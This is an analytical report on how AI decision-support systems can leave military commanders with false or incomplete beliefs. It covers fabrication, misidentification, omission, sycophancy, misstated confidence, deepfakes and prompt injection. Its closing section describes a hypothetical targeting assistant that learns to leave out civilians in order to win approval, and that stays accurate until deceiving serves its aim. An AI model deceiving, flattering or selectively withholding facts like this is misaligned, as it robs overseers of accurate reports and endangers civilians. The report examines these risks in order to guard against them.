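# False Beliefs from AI in Military Command: How Misplaced Trust Could Lead to Catastrophe

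## The risk, and how information reaches a commander

Military commanders seldom see firsthand what they are deciding about. A general who orders a strike on a missile site, or a president who weighs a response to a reported attack, relies on a picture that other people have put together from satellite images, intercepted messages, radar tracks and files. Software now does a growing share of that work. An AI decision support system uses artificial intelligence to analyse information, propose targets or rank options for a person who then decides. Although such a system doesn't fire weapons, it can still contribute to great harm, because a person with authority, sound aims and full control of the decision may give a disastrous order because of what the system led them to believe.

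The risk that a commander acts on a false belief from AI resembles two better-known dangers. One is an autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person making the choice. The other is a leader who chooses to start an unjust war or kill civilians, which accurate information only makes easier. If correcting the commander's belief a minute before the order goes out would change the order, the false belief was the problem. A leader with bad aims would proceed anyway, and an autonomous weapon's attack does not depend on what the commander believes.

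Requiring a person's approval, the usual remedy for autonomous weapons, does little where a person already approves every strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that decision support systems frame the decision before the human becomes involved. They note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover these systems.

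### Belief and trust

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case in which analysts ask a system to find targets. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts from nearby civilians who noticed unusual military movement. Suppose the system lists missile launchers in a walled compound, and the commander accepts this. If the vehicles are actually aid trucks, she holds a false belief. If they are launchers, but forty families are sheltering in the sheds behind them, her belief is true but incomplete, because it lacks a fact that would change her decision. Incomplete beliefs are probably harder to catch, since checking each statement in the report would reveal no errors.

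Trust is a person's readiness to act on what a source supplies without checking it first. An officer who marches his column to a bridge shown on the map trusts the map. Trustworthiness is the source's actual reliability at the task, so the map is trustworthy if the bridge still stands. Calibrated trust means relying on a source exactly as much as its reliability at the task warrants. US intelligence agencies took a similar view of generative AI, which produces text and images. According to Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024), they thought users should treat it as a "crazy, drunk friend" whose ideas are worth hearing but should not be the only basis for action.

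Reliability varies from task to task, even within one system. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A forecast of where a missile will land may deserve a great deal of trust. A forecast of what the enemy general will do next deserves much less, because nobody has an accurate model of him or can observe his intentions directly. A commander who has watched a system succeed at the first task may carry her confidence over to the second without noticing.

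Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. For example, an analyst may accept that aid trucks are launchers because the screen shows a high confidence score. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's output when it is right. An officer who saw the software mistake a tractor for a tank last week may ignore its accurate warning of a real tank today. Distrusting all machine output is therefore not a solution. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that AI-enabled intelligence work lets his forces carry out missions that would once have been impossible, but that deception with simple AI tools erodes leaders' confidence in digital information, whether or not it is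 true.

Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve an action before it goes ahead, as when the strike on the compound waits for the commander's signature. The decision is hers, but she may make it without knowing what she is approving.

### From the source to the order

The chain begins with a source, which may be a camera, a radio receiver, an informant or a stranger's post online. For example, a satellite might photograph vehicles under netting. The person who files the image can see shapes, a time and a place, but not what is beneath the nets or outside the frame, and she may not know whether the enemy parked dummies there to draw attention. Coverage is also uneven, and CSET lists sensor availability, deception and social media among the things that skew a military system's data.

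Someone then enters the compound in a database as a military vehicle park. Anyone who opens the record later can see the label and perhaps the date, but not the author's doubts. The entry also doesn't show what has changed on the ground since, a problem at the centre of the 2026 strike on Minab, in Iran. In a larger system, a record's readers are further removed from its author. The Pentagon's enterprise data efforts span 800 data sources and reach about 3 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

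Other records never come up in a search. Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg complained in an October 2026 memorandum that faulty classification procedures trap "vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Stovepipes are systems closed off from one another, and the note about the families in the sheds may sit in one.

Next, an AI system processes the information. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's illustration, it gives the analyst a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. This is more than many human summaries offer, but the analyst still cannot see why the system gave more weight to the intercepted calls than to the civilians' posts, or what it left out. He must open the sources to check whether they support the sentence that cites them. CSET warns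 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

Some conclusions an AI system reaches cannot be checked against a single source. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* includes a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom. An AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information predicts which units will struggle to be ready over the next 60 days, though no single document contains that assessment. Lee raised this as a problem of secrecy, but it also makes the prediction hard to verify, because an analyst would have to go back through all the files, which is the work the software was meant to save.

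The analyst is often the last person in the chain with both the access and the time to look at the underlying material. He may spend an afternoon reading the intercepts, or he may glance at the confidence score and accept the ranking. Either way, he forwards the same line, "launchers, compound, high confidence." The reader sees his conclusion and the name of his unit, but not whether he read the intercepts.

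His conclusion then goes into a formal report, with standard headings and standard phrases for degrees of certainty. The format makes reports quick to read and compare, but it also makes a poorly supported finding look the same as a well-supported one. Readers could tell them apart by provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what was done to it along the way, but a short report may include little of that. Software now helps write these reports too. According to MeriTalk, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told an audience in November 2026 that his team's Spot Report Agent had cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. He described the time saved as time for officials to coordinate their response to events. Some of that time was presumably spent typing, but some may have been spent reading the material, which gave a person a chance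 to notice something odd.

The commander receives a summary, a set of options and usually a recommendation, and she may not know that AI had any part in them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, one of Shanahan's (2025) main concerns about nuclear decisions is that AI in intelligence tools, sensors and conventional weapon systems can shape leaders' understanding of a crisis without their knowing it. The commander also cannot easily tell whether two reports that agree are independent. If both draw on the same database entry or the same model, they may share a mistake (correlated error), and the second report makes her more confident without giving her any new evidence.

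Time pressure can make people overlook the original question. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's illustration, the target prepares to move, and the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft and weapons already on station. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and her legal officer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the risk to people nearby. Their discussion is serious and lawful, but every option is based on the assumption that the vehicles are launchers.

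The last step is the order. The crew who carry it out can see coordinates, a time and proof of proper approval, but almost none of the evidence. Each earlier step added official backing and passed on less of the evidence. A pilot who doubts the target would have to weigh that doubt against the apparent agreement of everyone above him, without knowing that their agreement may rest on a single label in a database.

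### Which errors are catastrophic

In this report, a catastrophe means the use of a nuclear weapon, war between major powers, or mass civilian deaths. There is no agreed threshold for mass deaths, but thousands plainly qualify, whether they result from one order or from many orders that share an error. A single strike that kills the families in the compound is a grave wrong, and investigators may treat it as a crime, but it is a local error rather than a catastrophe if it leads to nothing further.

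Local errors can grow through repetition. If a system consistently mistakes trucks for launchers and staff apply its output to several hundred sites, the same mistake kills people at many of them. Local errors can also escalate when a small act provokes a large response. Boarding a cargo ship is usually a minor operation, but it could provoke such a response if American forces board a Chinese ship. That nearly happened in 2026 after a chatbot misidentified a cargo, according to CNN reporting relayed in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

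The time available determines how far anyone can retrace the chain before acting. Shanahan notes that those deciding on nuclear use may have days or weeks to deliberate, or only minutes under launch-on-warning, the practice of firing before incoming missiles land. He concedes that some of AI's individual effects may differ little from what came before, but he worries that failures compound across connected systems in a field where the worst case leaves no room for correction.

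### How far armed forces already rely on AI

The United States has set out its plans in unusual detail. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at all classification levels.

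Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what a system does and what its operators intend. He wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must clear where they slow fielding. Officials are to measure deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission. The memorandum also calls for benchmarks of "model objectivity", but that passage is chiefly about ideological "tuning". The memorandum's unclassified text sets no measure of how often a system's factual claims are right, which a commander would need to know to judge how far to trust it.

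The Department of War has adopted AI quickly. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, recalled in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI before the GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025. Five months later, the department's announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, reported that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform at least once. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026), put the total above 1.6 million in June, and Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million at the start of September, when the department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

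Later that month Stanley spoke of up to 2 million users a week, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported slightly more. A weekly number larger than the all-time total of three weeks earlier is odd. Either several hundred thousand people joined almost at once or officials changed how they count users. The half a million "power users" reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) may be a better guide to habitual use.

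These totals show how widely the tools have spread but give little indication of how many people use them for intelligence or targeting. Much military AI is used for office work, such as the Army chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. Other projects are closer to the chain of command. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, have agreed to supply AI for the department's classified networks, where the department expects it to "augment warfighter decision-making". The department is also looking for AI tools that use classified intelligence reports to track space and missile threats, according to ExecutiveGov.

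The US military uses Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, to combine intelligence and develop targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly built into it. In October 2026 the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own Maven accounts, according to a DefenseScoop report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026). According to the same article, an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February.

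Evidence about other armed forces is thinner. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite growing state use of decision support systems in Gaza and Ukraine, and American use in Iran. For China, Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* examines the military's interest in generative AI for intelligence work through its journals, research papers, patent applications and procurement records. These sources can show what officers and suppliers want to build, but they are weaker evidence of what Chinese commanders rely on today. The analysts also caution that their sources do not necessarily represent official policy.

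Nuclear forces have adopted AI more slowly, at least publicly. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he knew of no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. But he considered it "all but certain" that AI would be integrated indirectly, through the many conventional systems that feed information to NC3. That March, General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, had told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority over decisions.

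## How AI systems come to give false or incomplete information

An AI decision support system can mislead a commander even when its records are up to date and no enemy has planted false information in them. The causes are usually ordinary ones, such as developers rewarding a model for answering when it should have given no answer, developers training it on images of places unlike those where it will be used, or users asking for evidence on only one side of a question. An analyst may catch an invented fact by looking it up, but a missing caveat is harder to notice because there is no claim to check.

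### Fabrication

Fabrication, often called hallucination, occurs when a language model makes a fluent statement that its evidence does not support. Suppose an analyst asks which unit occupies a walled compound, and nothing in the files answers the question. A model that fabricates will give a plausible brigade number in the same tone as its accurate statements, perhaps citing a real document about something else.

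*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to the way developers train and grade models. A model first learns to predict how passages in a vast body of text continue. With enough text, it rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows rules. But no rule determines the name of a garrison's commander, so if the training text mentions him once or never, the model can't tell from the wording whether a sentence naming him is true. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat fabrication as an ordinary classification error and argue that a model will produce some false statements where it can't tell them from facts.

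Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a 100-question test, a model might reliably answer 70 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. It scores 70 if it leaves those 30 blank. If it guesses, it scores 76 and makes 24 false statements, on average. Developers who choose the model with the higher score therefore choose the one that guesses when it doesn't know.

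Deducting a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking, because the guessing model would then score 52. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough, while a nine-point penalty requires a chance above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since adding a few specialised tests for hallucination would leave the main incentive to guess in place. The penalty for targeting should surely be high, because an invented launcher could get the families in the compound killed, whereas a blank may take an hour of the analyst's time.

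Developers refine their models with ratings from people, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible but made-up answer can therefore earn a higher reward than admitting uncertainty. The same paper says that using another language model as the grader makes this worse.

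Experts disagree about whether engineers can eliminate fabrication. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, said in MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026) that builders would "eventually get rid of hallucinations", but that bad data would always remain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof means that some questions will produce false answers, but analysts may rarely ask those questions, and a system that declined to answer more often would fabricate less. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a steep fall in the error rate than an end to errors.

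In probably the best-known military case, a chatbot mistook the cargo of a Chinese ship for parts of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Thorne recounts in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that, according to CNN's sources, such errors are not uncommon across the intelligence community. These insider accounts don't establish how often the errors occur. Public benchmarks wouldn't settle that either, since a model that seldom errs on encyclopaedia questions may err often on the cargo of one ship, about which very little text exists.

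### Misidentification

To build software that recognises objects in images, developers collect pictures, label what is in them and adjust the software until its labels match theirs. The software picks up whatever visual patterns separate the labels in those pictures, including some that may have nothing to do with the object. If every training picture of a missile launcher shows it on sand, the sand may count towards the label "launcher". The software can then score well on new pictures from the same desert but fail on pictures taken in a muddy field, in snow or with a different camera.

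An image classifier may also have no way to indicate that an object is unlike anything in its training data. Many classifiers divide 100% among the labels their developers gave them. Suppose those labels are launcher, tank and bus, and the camera passes over an aid truck under netting. The software might return 85% launcher, 10% bus and 5% tank. The 85% means only that the picture looks more like the training pictures of launchers than like those of tanks or buses. But an analyst who sees "launcher, 85%" beside a box drawn around the vehicle will naturally take it as the chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

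Bharat Patel worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. He recalled in ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part* that after the project began in 2017, his colleagues received a lot of data that did not contain the relevant targets, and the resulting models performed poorly in operations. They had to keep collecting new data. When he later wanted to build a model for Army tanks, the heat-sensor data he needed did not exist, so the team built a recording box and placed it beside the sensor. Patel now works for Accenture, which sponsored the interview and has a commercial interest in the idea that data is the hard part. However, his account of Maven's early failure is specific and reflects poorly on a programme he worked on.

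Developers keep collecting data and retraining, so an accuracy figure for military image recognition means little without a date and a description of the test. Maven's poor early results are weak evidence about the system in use today, and a good result from last summer's exercise is weak evidence of how a system would perform in a winter campaign in a city. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, ask whether the Pentagon can evaluate AI systems at all before it deploys them. Alexander recommends trying new tools in realistic settings, such as the Army's National Training Center, before expanding their use. That would help, but the centre is in the Mojave Desert, so a system that passed there would still be untested in towns and forests.

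Image recognition can also prevent a wrongful strike. In an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that US forces were once about to target a man who turned out to be a farmer walking across a field. The software detected him very quickly, while the people watching took about 40 seconds, and the strike was called off in time. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the explanation above. Developers had presumably trained the software on many images of people walking in the open, and aid trucks under netting are much rarer.

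### Omission

Every summary leaves things out, but omission becomes a failure when it leaves the reader with an incomplete belief. A language model asked for five lines must drop most of its material, usually without being told what decision the commander is about to make. Caveats are especially easy to lose because they tend to sit in subordinate clauses, they take up room, and the main statement reads well without them. The user sees a short paragraph that looks complete, and every sentence in it may be true.

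US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the rest of the military, adopted tools of this kind during the 2026 war with Iran. Its chief data and AI officer described them to DefenseScoop in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA) describes a tool that scanned incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as those about restrictions on bases or overflights. Another tool summarised the past 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, which the official said used to take four to five people hours. About half of the 33 prototypes were still in use at the time of the interview. DefenseScoop did not report any independent check of the time savings, and neither article includes a measurement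 of what the summaries left out.

An AI summary of diplomatic cables could omit a warning that a commander needs. For example, an embassy might report that the host government permits American overflights, but that the ambassador doubts the permission will survive a parliamentary vote on Thursday. If the summary reads only "overflights permitted", a planner could route Friday's tanker aircraft through that country's airspace. The tool might also leave out a second cable, about the mood in parliament, because that cable doesn't mention aircraft. Spain did block access early in the operation, according to reporting cited by The Vanguard USA. When an officer wrote the summary, the commander could at least ask him what he had left out and why.

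The same difficulty arises earlier, when software selects what analysts will read. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, quotes Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign. Hawkins described the AI products as tools that assist human experts in a rigorous process, supporting the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, so some screening is unavoidable, but analysts can verify only the data that gets through it.

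Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in a day, five of them vital, and screening software passes on 200, including four of the vital ones. The analysts check all 200 carefully and write a report with no false statements. But the report omits the fifth vital message, a neighbour's post about families moving into the compound's sheds, because it was among the 9,800 that nobody opened. Engineers call the share of relevant items that a search finds its recall, which here is 80%. To estimate recall, somebody has to read a sample of the discarded messages, although the screening was meant to spare the analysts that work.

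AI systems can omit dissent in the same way. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that describes the night of 1 May 2011, when President Obama's advisers had much the same data but gave him differing assessments of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. The essay then describes a hypothetical AI system that merges their views into a probability of 63.7%. That figure looks precise, but it omits the advisers' disagreement and the assumptions behind it.

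An average can hide disagreement. If four advisers each put the chance at 64%, the average is 64%, but it is also 64% if two put it at 95% and two at 33%. In the first case, the president has a shared, moderate judgment to act on. In the second, he should find out what one pair has noticed or assumed that the other has not, but the average gives him no reason to ask.

### One-sided search and flattery

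An AI system may also mislead by doing exactly what the user requested. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business whom U.S. Central Command (2023) hired as its first AI adviser, gave an example in an interview published on the night of the US elections in November 2026. *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی*, published by the Iranian news outlet Young Journalists Club and credited to the Fars agency, describes his example. A member of the armed forces suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. He asks an AI system to find evidence that he is right. Within seconds it gives him 15,000 items that seem to support him, but the house may still be entirely the wrong target.

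The Iranian article is openly hostile to the US military, so its wording of Moore's views deserves some caution, but the example does not depend on the article's reliability. All 15,000 items could be true and still give an incomplete picture, because the system selected only items that fitted the suspicion and left out others, such as the children leaving the house for school each morning. A large database will contain many items that fit almost any suspicion about almost any house. A useful comparison would be the same request about the house next door. If that returned 14,000 items, the original 15,000 would be very weak evidence for the suspicion.

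How much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how much more often it appears when the suspicion is true than when it is false. Suppose one in 100 houses in the district has a military use (the base rate, or probability before any new evidence), and a black pickup is parked outside 60% of the military houses and 50% of the ordinary ones. Seeing the pickup multiplies the odds that a house is military by 60/50, or 1.2, which raises the probability from 1% to about 1.2%.

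Suppose the database holds 50 records of the same pickup, from several cameras and a few reports that copied one another. They are still evidence of one parked truck, so the probability should stay near 1.2%. If the analyst mistakes them for 50 independent signs, he will multiply the odds by 1.2 fifty times and get a probability of about 99%. Few analysts do this calculation on paper, but a screen full of supporting items can lead them to make the same mistake. The Iranian article makes a similar point, that much of such a collection may rest on one original source, on duplicates or on chains of inference.

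In Moore's example the user asked for one side, but a chatbot may also lean towards a user's view when he asks a neutral question, if his wording shows what he believes. Researchers call this sycophancy. *The System Hallucination Scale* attributes it partly to the same human ratings that reward confident answers, because raters have been shown to prefer responses that agree with them. Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, reports in *TI pioneer* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly thinks developers have trained today's chatbots to please, so that they give people the answers they expect even when those answers are false.

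The way an analyst phrases a question can affect the model's answer. An analyst could ask about the same photographs, "What is this compound used for?" or "We believe this compound is a launch site; what is your assessment?" The second question indicates which answer would please him. If the model replies "consistent with a launch site", he is likely to count that as a second opinion, although it may be little more than his own opinion repeated. Manson said in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the US military knows about sycophancy and hallucination in these systems and does not yet have sufficient fixes for either.

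### Misstated confidence

A source is well calibrated if its claims turn out true as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence should be true. Calibration is a property of the source, whereas calibrated trust, as defined earlier, is a property of the person relying on it. A commander who accepts the stated confidence of a badly calibrated source will trust it too much or too little, even if she is careful.

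Suppose a system makes 100 claims about vehicles at 90% confidence, and 70 of them are true. A commander who relied on the stated confidence would expect 10 errors but get 30. Manson told GZERO Media that adding language models had raised Maven's throughput from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. If the same error rate applied to 5,000 targets, 1,500 would be wrong, when the commander had allowed for 500. These percentages are invented for illustration and do not describe Maven's accuracy.

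Reading every "90%" as "70%" may not correct the problem, because the system may be more accurate in some situations than in others. Perhaps 50 of the 100 claims concerned vehicles in open desert, like those in the training pictures, and 45 of these were true. The other 50 concerned vehicles in towns, and only 25 were true. The stated 90% was then right for the desert but far too high for the towns. A commander who discounted every claim to 70% would be too doubtful in the desert and still much too trusting in the towns, where civilians are more likely to be nearby.

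Research is divided on whether language models are well calibrated. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers, which suggests that they have usable internal signals of uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate the probability that they are correct. Both may be right, because a multiple-choice question gives the model a short list of answers to divide the probability among, while a question about what an enemy unit is doing does not. Intelligence work mostly involves the second kind of question, so it seems safer to assume that models will be overconfident. When a model writes "high confidence" in a draft report, it may be repeating a phrase common in such reports, without any measurement of how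 often such judgments prove correct.

Measuring an AI system's calibration requires knowing which of its claims were true, which is often impossible in war. After a strike on a compound, the wreckage may not show whether the vehicles there were launchers or trucks. Forces rarely inspect sites that the system dismissed, so wrong dismissals may go undiscovered. Exercises avoid this problem because the organisers know what each target really is, but the results apply only to similar conditions.

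### What a careful reader could catch

Fabrication is the failure a reader is most likely to catch. An invented claim may contradict another line of the report, or cite a document that does not exist or does not support it. But a careful reader also needs to know the subject. In one experiment, Thorne and his colleagues found that non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong answers about physics from genuine expertise. An officer who knows shipping might doubt a claim about cargo that a colleague without that knowledge would accept. Secrecy also makes claims harder to check, because an analyst who finds no record behind a claim may lack access to the file.

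When an AI system misidentifies a vehicle in an image, readers can challenge the label as long as the image accompanies it. A trained analyst may notice that the "launcher" has the wheels of a delivery truck, or that netting hides too much of the vehicle to identify it. If the report contains only the words "launchers, compound, high confidence", readers have no image to check the label against.

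Readers can detect one-sided search and flattery mainly from the question put to the AI. A reader who sees that the analyst asked for proof of his hunch will discount the 15,000 items, and even without the question, a list that long with no contrary evidence should arouse suspicion. But reports normally pass on only the findings, and a finding that came from a leading question looks like any other.

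Readers cannot tell from a single report whether an AI system is overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated system will be wrong about one time in ten when it is 90% confident. They would need to compare a long record of the system's claims with the outcomes, and they are unlikely to have that record when they read the report.

An omission usually leaves no trace. A summary that reads "overflights permitted" looks the same whether or not the cable also mentioned Thursday's vote, and the planner can find out only by opening the cable or hearing about the vote from someone else.

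## Deliberate deception by adversaries and by AI systems

The errors described so far occur where training data is thin, a summary is short or a question is loaded, and many of them do not affect any decision. A deceiver chooses a falsehood that will affect one, so high average accuracy is much less reassuring. Suppose a staff checks 100 of its 10,000 reports at random. If 200 reports contain ordinary mistakes, the check has about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If an enemy has planted a single false report to influence the commander's decision tonight about a compound, the check has a 1% chance of finding it.

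An adversary can deceive a military command by forging or corrupting the evidence that the command reads. The command's own AI system could also, in principle, deceive it if training left the system with aims that a false report would serve.

### How forged evidence reaches a command

A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI to look or sound genuine. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that deceit has always been part of war, but now nearly anyone in a conflict can generate realistic audio, video and text of the other side's leaders.

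A forged video usually starts outside the command's channels. Someone posts it, news sites repeat it, and an officer who monitors social media files it. Once it has an official record number, later readers may not see that it began as an anonymous post.

A forged satellite image could show launchers in an empty yard, or hide launchers that are there and leave a commander feeling safe when she is not. Most people notice when a familiar face moves oddly, but few can tell whether an overhead picture of a yard is genuine. Forgeries are harder to insert into a satellite feed that the command controls than among pictures from commercial companies or the internet.

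An intruder can corrupt data without altering a picture. Changing a building's entry from "clinic" to "vehicle park", for example, misleads every person and program that reads it. Corrupted training data has wider effects, because software trained on pictures that mislabel one kind of vehicle could misread every vehicle of that kind. An analyst would also have no single false document to examine.

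Any of these can deceive a leader directly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how someone used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to try to get information from his counterparts. Forgeries can also influence a leader through public pressure. A president may know that a film of a massacre is fake and still face crowds demanding retaliation. If he attacks to satisfy them, better intelligence for him would not have prevented the attack, because it was the crowds who held the false belief.

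Adversaries can also deceive commanders through the AI system that reads the data. Software that screens thousands of posts may take in forgeries that no person has looked at. Its summary then reports what a video appeared to show, but leaves out the odd voice or shadow that might have made an analyst suspicious. Adversaries can also put instructions for the AI system in the outside material it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

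Developers have made progress against prompt injection. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the model, gives a 99.79% success rate in resisting such attacks, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for repeated attempts is more useful here because an enemy can keep trying. However, Gray Swan tested for harmful actions such as data theft, and causing a model to slant an intelligence summary might be easier or harder.

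### Forgeries in recent wars, and the nuclear case

A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another led people to believe that President Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare full mobilisation. Dumbacher (2025) describes both in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, a Foreign Affairs article. According to the Lowy Institute, India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, watched each other through "a fog of AI-generated half-truths" during their fighting in May 2025.

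There is no public evidence that any of these forgeries changed a military command's decision, and Ukrainian forces fought on. Older forms of deception have changed such decisions. In 1944, the Allies' dummy tanks and false radio traffic helped convince German commanders that the main landing would come at Calais. Commanders today can probably still be deceived.

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the consequences could be far worse in a nuclear crisis. A US president does not have to consult anyone before ordering the use of nuclear weapons. A land-based missile can reach its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. American and Russian forces are prepared to launch on warning, which leaves a leader only minutes to judge whether an attack has begun.

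During those minutes, Dumbacher writes, officials may look beyond radar and satellite data to foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news for context. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then decide what information to pass to their superiors and how to present it. A deepfake could enter the assessment at that point and lead officials to misread a real event. In her examples, an American leader who has watched a deepfake mistakes a real Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or a real Chinese exercise for an attack on US allies.

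Dumbacher's argument depends on how much weight officials would give to unverified material. She cites no case in which a deepfake entered a nuclear assessment, and radar that shows no missiles is strong evidence against a video of a launch order. She also notes that US policy allows the president to wait until a weapon has landed. But a test or an exercise produces real sensor readings, and officials would then look to other sources to judge the intention behind it. A forged speech could mislead them. Leaders may also see the forgery before their advisers do. Dumbacher observes that President Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes, and that policymakers may trust their own eyes and devices over an intelligence assessment.

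Such evidence is much weaker when forgery is easy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an adviser thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that an exercise is cover for an attack, and then sees a video of the enemy leader ordering the attack. Such a video would surface in half of all real attacks. When forgery was difficult, one might have appeared in only one harmless exercise in 10,000, so seeing it would raise the probability of attack to about 83%. If forged videos now appear in one of every 20 harmless exercises, the same video raises it to only about 1%. An adviser who still reasons as if forgery were difficult will be badly misled. One who has adjusted will avoid that error but get little help from even a genuine video.

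For that reason, the procedures for handling a video may matter more than anyone's ability to spot a fake. In *Pyrite or Panic*, Wilde (2025) likewise looks to institutions rather than digital tools for a backstop against deepfakes.

No public case supports the claim, in an opinion piece republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), that synthetic content already shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, often with more impact than traditional intelligence.

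### Why an AI system might mislead the people it advises

Developers shape an AI system's aims through training rather than writing them out line by line, and that training may reward something they never meant to encourage, as it does when test scores favour guessing. Suppose a developer trains a targeting assistant partly on how often commanders approve its proposals. Commanders mostly approve accurate proposals, so the system becomes accurate. But they approve proposals less often when families are mentioned nearby, so the training also rewards leaving out that information.

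Deception by an AI system here means output that gives people a false or incomplete belief because that belief serves the system's aim. The system need not be conscious or hostile. In the example, nobody intended the result, and every sentence in the proposal may be true.

The proposal would look just like one whose summary had left out the families for lack of space, which the analyst could fix by asking for 20 lines instead of five. But a system that leaves the families out because mentioning them makes approval less likely will leave them out of 20 lines too, and fill the space with accurate details about the vehicles.

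A deceptive AI system would also choose when to mislead. A system that fabricates by mistake does so about supply depots and garrison commanders as readily as about the target of an imminent strike, so its users have many chances to catch it. A deceptive system could be accurate for months because accuracy served its aim, and mislead only when a false belief served that aim better. Its past accuracy would therefore be poor evidence that it could be trusted on the most important decisions.

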